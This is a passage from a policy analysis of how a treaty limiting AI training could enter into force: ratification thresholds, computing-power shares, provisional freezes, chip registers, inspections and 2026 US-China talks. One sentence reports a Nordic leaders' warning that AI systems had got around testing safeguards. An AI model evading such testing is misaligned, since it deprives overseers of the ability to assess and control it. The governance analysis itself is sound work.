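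Requiring ratification by **any two states** always lets the treaty start, but it gives neither power any assurance that the other will join, so each would hold back its ratification until the other was ready. They could solve this by depositing their ratifications on the same day, as the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention did. But the treaty would not require this, and a government that wanted its legislature's approval first would have to seek it without knowing what the other would do.

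If the treaty took effect once **any sixty states** had ratified it, the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, could both ratify and still not be bound until 58 others had joined. They could get round that by making a bilateral agreement, but then the multilateral treaty would have added nothing. Sixty other states could also bring the treaty into force without limiting any of the leading American or Chinese developers.

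One common reason to require a high number of ratifications is to share the costs of a treaty organisation among more states. That reason would not apply to the MIRI draft, because the members of its executive council would fund the budget.

If the agreement requires **both the United States and China** to ratify before it takes effect, neither has to fear being bound without the other. But each gets a veto, and the agreement cannot take effect in the other three situations.

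A condition that names **the United States, China and the chip suppliers** fails in all four situations, because each extra party named is another that can keep the agreement from taking effect, as with the 44 states listed in the nuclear test ban treaty.

If the treaty took effect once states with 55 per cent of computing power had ratified it, the United States could block it but China could not. The treaty could therefore bind the United States without binding China, the outcome the Senate would be least likely to accept.

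### Who has the computing power?

The best public figures on each country's share of AI computing power are rough. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance, China about 15 per cent and all other countries about 10 per cent.

Those clusters made up only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The data show only that the United States had at least 7.5 per cent of the total and China at least 1.5 per cent. Any stronger claim assumes that the clusters missing from the survey are spread among countries in the same way. That may be wrong, since companies and governments differ in how much they disclose, and many new data centres have opened since early 2025.

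Suppose the estimates are right, and drafters want to require a share that gives both powers a veto without naming them. The required share would have to be more than 85 per cent, because the other countries have that much without China. It could not be more than 90 per cent, because the two powers together would then be unable to bring the treaty into force.

Such a share generally exists only if China has more computing power than all countries besides itself and the United States combined. If China had 15 per cent and the others 20, any share high enough to give China a veto would also let those other countries block the treaty together. An error of a few percentage points would be enough to change which states had a veto, and the survey's error could easily be larger.

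Drafters would also have to decide which country a data centre's computing power counts towards. Chips that an American company owns in the Gulf could count towards the host country's share or that of the United States. Counting by location would let companies change these shares by building abroad, much as shipowners can by changing flags. Counting by ownership would raise the American share and give the host government, which could inspect the site, no credit for the chips.

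Small data centres would be hard to count. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 top-end chips of 2022 design are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

An agreement on AI chips would itself produce better figures, but they would come too late to help decide whether it should enter into force. Under the MIRI draft, states have to register their chips only after that point. Kyoto avoided this problem because industrialised countries were already reporting their emissions under an earlier treaty. Until states report their chips in some similar way, a weighted condition for AI would start with a dispute over the numbers. Naming the two powers in the condition gives the same protection without requiring any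 measurement.

### The countries that make the chips

MIRI notes that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A treaty that included those countries could control who gets new chips. That is a good reason to want them as members, but a weaker reason to require their ratification before the treaty can take effect.

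Taiwan is the hardest case. It produces most of the world's AI chips, but China regards it as part of its territory and would not accept a treaty that named it as a state. Taiwan also could not deposit a ratification with the UN Secretary-General, who follows the UN's position that it is not a separate state. A condition requiring Taiwan's ratification could therefore never be met.

Scher and colleagues suggest a way round this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. It could make a similar arrangement for its chip factories. The AI treaty could require this arrangement by a deadline after entry into force. If the arrangement were instead a condition for entry into force, a dispute over Taiwan's status could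 block the whole agreement.

The Netherlands could ratify like any other state, but naming it in the entry-into-force condition would let one medium-sized government hold up a deal between the two largest. It would probably not want to, but companies that sell chip-making machines, or a power looking for a way to delay, might press it to do so.

Chip-supplying states could help the treaty more by joining early than by being on the list of states that must ratify before it takes effect. If parties agreed not to sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties, states that stayed out would lose access to those supplies once the treaty was in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention's restrictions on trade in chemicals worked this way, and the government of Russia, which joined late, cited them as a reason to join. The MIRI draft already requires parties to control exports to non-parties.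 But this pressure exists only once the treaty is in force, which is another reason to keep the list of required states short.

### How long can an AI agreement wait?

An AI agreement can become outdated while governments ratify it. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so a given amount of computation produces a more capable system each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three a year.

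The table applies that rate to the time some earlier treaties took to enter into force after signature or opening for signature. The last column shows how much more the same amount of computation could achieve by the end of the wait.

| Treaty | Months | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 2 | 1.2 times |
| New START | 10 | 2.5 times |
| Mine Ban Convention | 15 | 4 times |
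| High seas agreement | 28 | 13 times |
| Prohibition Treaty | 40 | 39 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 51.5 | 111 times |

Suppose governments sign an agreement that limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP, and it takes as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. By then, a model trained within the limit could be as capable as one that needed about 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement was signed. That is about ten times the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

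Progress may not keep to this rate, because some advances come in jumps. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. They also expect progress to speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. But efficiency is only one of the things that determine how dangerous a model is, and a treaty with duties to test models or report accidents would go out of date much more slowly than one with a numerical limit.

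Most drafts let an official body or a conference lower the limit. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to review it once a year and an argument for reviewing it every couple of months. But those bodies would not exist until the treaty was in force. The text could instead set a limit that falls automatically from the day of signature, for example to a third of its previous level each year, so that late entry into force would not delay the reductions.

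Delay would also encourage developers to rush, as France and China did with their last nuclear tests. The MIRI draft treats every model made before entry into force as an existing one, which its owner could keep using but could not train further by more than 10²³ FLOP. A company that expected the agreement to take effect in a year would have a strong reason to finish its largest training runs before then. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in mid-2025.

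Drafters could reduce the rush to train models before the treaty takes effect by using the date of signature to decide which models count as existing ones, much as the Montreal Protocol used 1986 as its baseline year. When the treaty took effect, developers would have to withdraw any models trained after signature. This would work poorly for models that a company had released for anyone to download, because nobody could recall every copy.

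The table also shows that a treaty can take effect very quickly when it needs only a few willing states to ratify it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed three ratifications and New START two, and both took effect in less than a year. High thresholds add delay even when no government objects, because dozens of parliaments have to vote. But START II also needed only two ratifications and never took effect, so a condition that names the United States and China could bring an AI agreement into force faster than any other, or prevent it from taking effect at all.

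### Wait for both powers, or start with the willing?

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would be viable unless both the United States and China were parties. They expect these two to negotiate first, and other countries to join because of American and Chinese influence or, if necessary, under the threat of sanctions.

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland warned in a two-page paper, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body.

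Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that the leaders in the chat saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, described leaders who step forward and ask "where can we take responsibility".

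The two sides disagree partly because they have different obligations in mind. MIRI wants to stop the development of more powerful systems. For that purpose, its own rough estimates from 2025 suggest how much each of the four situations would be worth:

- If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.
- If everyone but China stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.
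- If everyone but the United States stopped, or only sixty other states did, the leading American companies could simply carry on.

MIRI campaigns for a halt, and nobody can measure such gaps precisely, but the order of the three results does not depend on the exact figures. A ban on advanced training achieves little unless both powers accept it, so letting either of them block it does little harm. This is an important difference from the test-ban treaty, which gave Bangladesh and Peru the same veto as the nuclear powers.

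A veto would still let either government demand concessions in return for ratifying, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol, and the other could not go ahead without that ratification. Supporters of an early start can also point out that waiting has produced no binding limits so far, and that each year of delay makes them harder to set.

Duties to test models, report accidents and share findings are useful no matter which other states accept them. A group of sixty states could require foreign companies to test a model before selling it in the group's markets. The rule would apply to American and Chinese developers even if their governments had not consented to it. Some companies might stay out of those markets, as the Meta case suggests. The group would be stronger if it included the EU and the countries that supply chip-making equipment, though the United States might well retaliate against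 restrictions on its companies.

Another risk of starting early is that the two powers may refuse to join an organisation whose rules others have written. The early members would then have to decide whether to change the terms. The first parties to the law of the sea convention changed theirs, but the United States still did not join. The Council of Europe's negotiators made concessions to the United States in advance, but it has not joined their treaty so far either.

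Different obligations should have different entry conditions. The testing and reporting duties could take effect on a fixed date once perhaps twenty or thirty states had ratified. The limit on training could take effect as soon as both the United States and China had ratified, however few others had joined. A waiver like Tlatelolco's could let any other state accept the limit earlier for itself.

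In the first situation in the table, this arrangement would put the training limit into force between the two powers at once. In the other three, the testing rules would take effect but the training limit would not, so the limit would never bind one power while the other was free. The arrangement would not make a reluctant government ratify. A state that disliked the training limit could accept only the testing duties, and its rivals might see that as a way to look cooperative while giving up little. But its refusal would delay only the part of the treaty that depends on its participation.

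## Could an AI agreement start working before it is ratified?

Even an agreement to limit AI training that needed only American and Chinese ratification could wait months or years for a vote in the US Senate. Governments could start carrying out some of its duties on the day they sign it, and could begin warning each other of incidents even earlier. Other duties depend on foreign inspectors or control over private property, which governments rarely accept before ratification.

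| Duty | Earliest realistic start | What could carry it | New law or access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning others of serious incidents | Before signature | A political arrangement, or provisional application to make it binding | Companies must tell their own government |
| Reporting large data centres and training runs | Signature | Provisional application, with an interim body to receive the reports | A reporting law and protection for company secrets |
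| Freezing training above a limit | Signature | Provisional application; perhaps the interim duty | Power to stop companies |
| Tracking chips | Signature for sales records, later for a full register | Provisional application, with an interim body to keep the records | Records from chip makers and sellers |
| Inspecting sites | Signature for practice visits, entry into force for compulsory ones | An interim body for practice; provisional application in theory | Foreign access to sites |
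| Moving or disabling hardware | Entry into force | None of the three | Power over private property, and money for compensation |

The interim duty of signatories can carry little of this, because it cannot oblige a government to send a report or admit an inspector.

Governments would probably report less before ratification than after it. Under the MIRI draft, a party must hand over all the training code and data, and an estimate of the computation, before a large training run begins. Until the agreement is ratified, governments could report only the run's date, site, number of chips and expected total FLOP.

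The last two duties in the table are much harder to start early. The draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, up to 20 times a year. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation. It is unlikely to do that for a treaty that the Senate might still reject.

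### A training run between signature and entry into force

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a government signs it on 1 March. On 1 June, before the treaty takes effect, a company in that country starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 top-end chips of 2022 design. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes about twelve days, so by mid-June the company has a model trained with a hundred times the computation the treaty would allow.

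On the impossibility reading of Article 18, the run is lawful because the government can still enforce the ban from the day it takes effect. The run would be unlawful only if it produced the uncontrollable system the treaty exists to prevent, since complying afterwards would then be pointless. But as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People would therefore learn whether the run was lawful only after it had finished.

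Whether the government acted in bad faith depends on its motive. It could call the run ordinary business if the company had scheduled it a year earlier. If officials had urged the company to finish before the ban, the government would be in breach, but other states would have to prove what was said in conversations they had not heard.

The core-bargain reading counts against the run, since the treaty's main purpose is to stop such training. Even so, the government would have two defences:

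- Article 18 forbids acts by states, and here a company acted. This could succeed if the government had no legal power to stop the run.
- The MIRI draft lets owners keep using models made before entry into force, so one more such model can hardly defeat its purpose. This is weaker, because the draft tolerates older models mainly for want of a way to recall those already released.

Drafters could avoid the whole argument with a standstill clause, which would apply the ban provisionally. It might read:

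> From the day both the United States and China have signed, no signatory shall carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each signatory shall also stop any other such run in its territory, including one already under way. A signatory may end these duties on 90 days' notice.

This wording covers companies as well as governments, and nobody has to prove a motive. It also protects whichever power signs first from being bound alone. An end date, like the 120-day limit in the armed forces treaty, would discourage legislatures from relying on the freeze instead of ratifying the treaty.

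The standstill clause would still need support in domestic law. A government can halt its own training runs at once, but it usually needs legislation to halt a company's. The United States passed its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 1998, the year after it ratified. If the clause excused any signatory whose laws prevented it from complying, it would invite the same dispute that arose under the Energy Charter Treaty in the Yukos case. It would be better to have each government declare, when it signs, which runs it cannot yet stop.

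### Buying and hiding chips before the start date

Using the signature date to decide which models count as existing would reduce the rush to finish large training runs, but it would not stop anyone from stockpiling chips. The MIRI draft lets the executive council cap yearly chip production and forbids parties from splitting up clusters to keep them off the register. Both rules start only at entry into force. Until then, a government could buy chips and scatter them in groups of 16, the largest number the draft leaves unmonitored. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025.

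Even a fairly small hidden stock of these chips would matter. A government that later connected 1,000 of them could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about twelve days, and outsiders might not find a site that small.

Drafters could require each state to list in a register the chips it held on the day of signature, not on the day the treaty takes effect. Inspectors could later compare the register with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. States could also declare their chips in stages. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 chips within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days. They warn that a slower schedule gives states more time to hide chips they have not yet declared.

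China may have a particular reason to resist an early register. The draft requires the location and, where available, the serial number of every chip in a large cluster, which would help the United States trace chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations after the November summit. A promise not to use the register to enforce export controls might help, but China would have little reason to believe it.

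### Would rivals trust a freeze that is easy to leave?

Provisional application is easy to leave, which is a bigger problem for AI than for most weapons. Without a notice period, a government could have a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP within two weeks of leaving a freeze. Once the MIRI draft is in force, however, a state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. During a provisional freeze, each of the two states that matter most could suspect the other of preparing to leave when it was ready, in which case provisional application would be worth little between them.

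States sometimes respect limits they could easily abandon. Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. Russia and the United States still said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Each presumably expected that if it built more, the other would too. But without inspections neither could fully confirm that the other was complying, and deploying hundreds of extra warheads takes far longer than training an AI model.

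The objection is also weaker for reporting than for the freeze, because if a state reports its data centres for a year and then leaves, the others keep what they have learned. For the freeze, drafters could let every signatory leave on the same date as the first one to give notice, so that no state would gain a head start by leaving first.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees for the full agreement, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. Neither government is likely to accept these before ratification. A provisional freeze could therefore give governments some months to ratify, but it could not replace a treaty that is harder to leave. A notice period does not address cheating by a signatory that stays in the freeze, so governments would need a way to check compliance before relying on the freeze for long.

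### What an interim body could build first

Signatories could create an interim technical body by resolution, as the test-ban treaty's signatories did. It could start by agreeing on data formats. The MIRI draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, so someone would have to decide how many H100s each Chinese chip counts as. Governments would also need a common way to count the FLOP in a training run, including any later training of the same model. Otherwise, two honest governments could report the same run differently. None of this work requires access to secret sites.

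Verification methods will take longer. Inspectors must be able to tell whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. An interim body could test ways of doing this at a few data centres whose owners volunteered. The tests would also show how much inspectors could learn without seeing trade secrets.

Chips that report their own location or limit their own use would eventually reduce the need for inspectors' visits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers would need two to five years to make such features secure against a capable state that feared being caught, though less secure versions might be ready within months. They knew of no significant progress towards the secure features in 2025. Once the features were ready, they think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking those chips. If this work started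 only when the treaty entered into force, the treaty might have to rely on inspectors for its first several years.

Training inspectors early has a good precedent. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a month after it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles and more than four months before the treaty took effect. According to Wasil and colleagues, the agency trained inspectors, organised their visits and escorted Soviet inspectors around American sites. Washington and Beijing could each set up such an agency without waiting for an international body, and under the MIRI draft, both are expected to run their own verification anyway.

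### Why AI needs more access than a seismic network

Training an AI model produces nothing like the shock waves that the test-ban network records from abroad. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its size, waste heat and power lines. According to the draft, one H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, but 1,000 draw only 0.7 megawatts. Even when a site is easy to find, its heat does not show what the chips are computing.

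An AI body limited to distant observation could therefore list most of the largest data centres but could not confirm that their operators were obeying a freeze. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first. The test-ban network, by contrast, can detect most nuclear tests without site visits.

Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap. Scher and colleagues think probably only hundreds of researchers are critical to developing the most advanced models, and a secret training run would need some of them. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers under their own laws now, without admitting anyone from abroad. This would work less well in countries where people had good reason to doubt the protection.

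### From an incident channel to an agreement

MIRI's team does not expect governments to adopt its full draft at once. It outlines a six-stage path, which it calls a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The last two stages concern what the world would do once the agreement was working. The table compares the first four with what the United States and China had announced by early December 2026.

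| Stage | Main steps | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint declaration on banned uses of AI; both states track chips and study verification | A reported understanding on military AI |
| 2 | Secure communication channel; yearly confidential disclosures; advance notice of large runs | Channel agreed, but no known agreement on disclosures or notice |
| 3 | Negotiations on limits; joint tests of verification | No known negotiations |
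| 4 | The full agreement takes effect | – |

Stages 1 and 2 need no treaty, so the two governments could carry them out without a ratification vote. But the path has no separate step between signature and entry into force, where provisional application or a standstill clause would fit. As MIRI summarises them, none of the draft's fifteen articles provides for either.

The channel comes from a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless in a press statement, but a treaty would need one definition. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026)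 notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

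Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Neither government appears to have announced the results of a separate November round of the dialogue. The leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which gives them another chance to take it further.

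UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a wider arrangement. In Barbados on 23 November, he urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

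A binding treaty is very unlikely to be in force by November 2027, since even the Mine Ban Convention took more than a year to enter into force after opening for signature. At best, governments could have a political framework or a newly signed text by then. An interim body could begin work on common testing methods under either, even if the United States stayed out.

Without waiting for a signed text, Washington and Beijing could make their own channel more useful by naming the offices that would answer an alert, agreeing on which incidents to report, and adding advance notice of the largest training runs.
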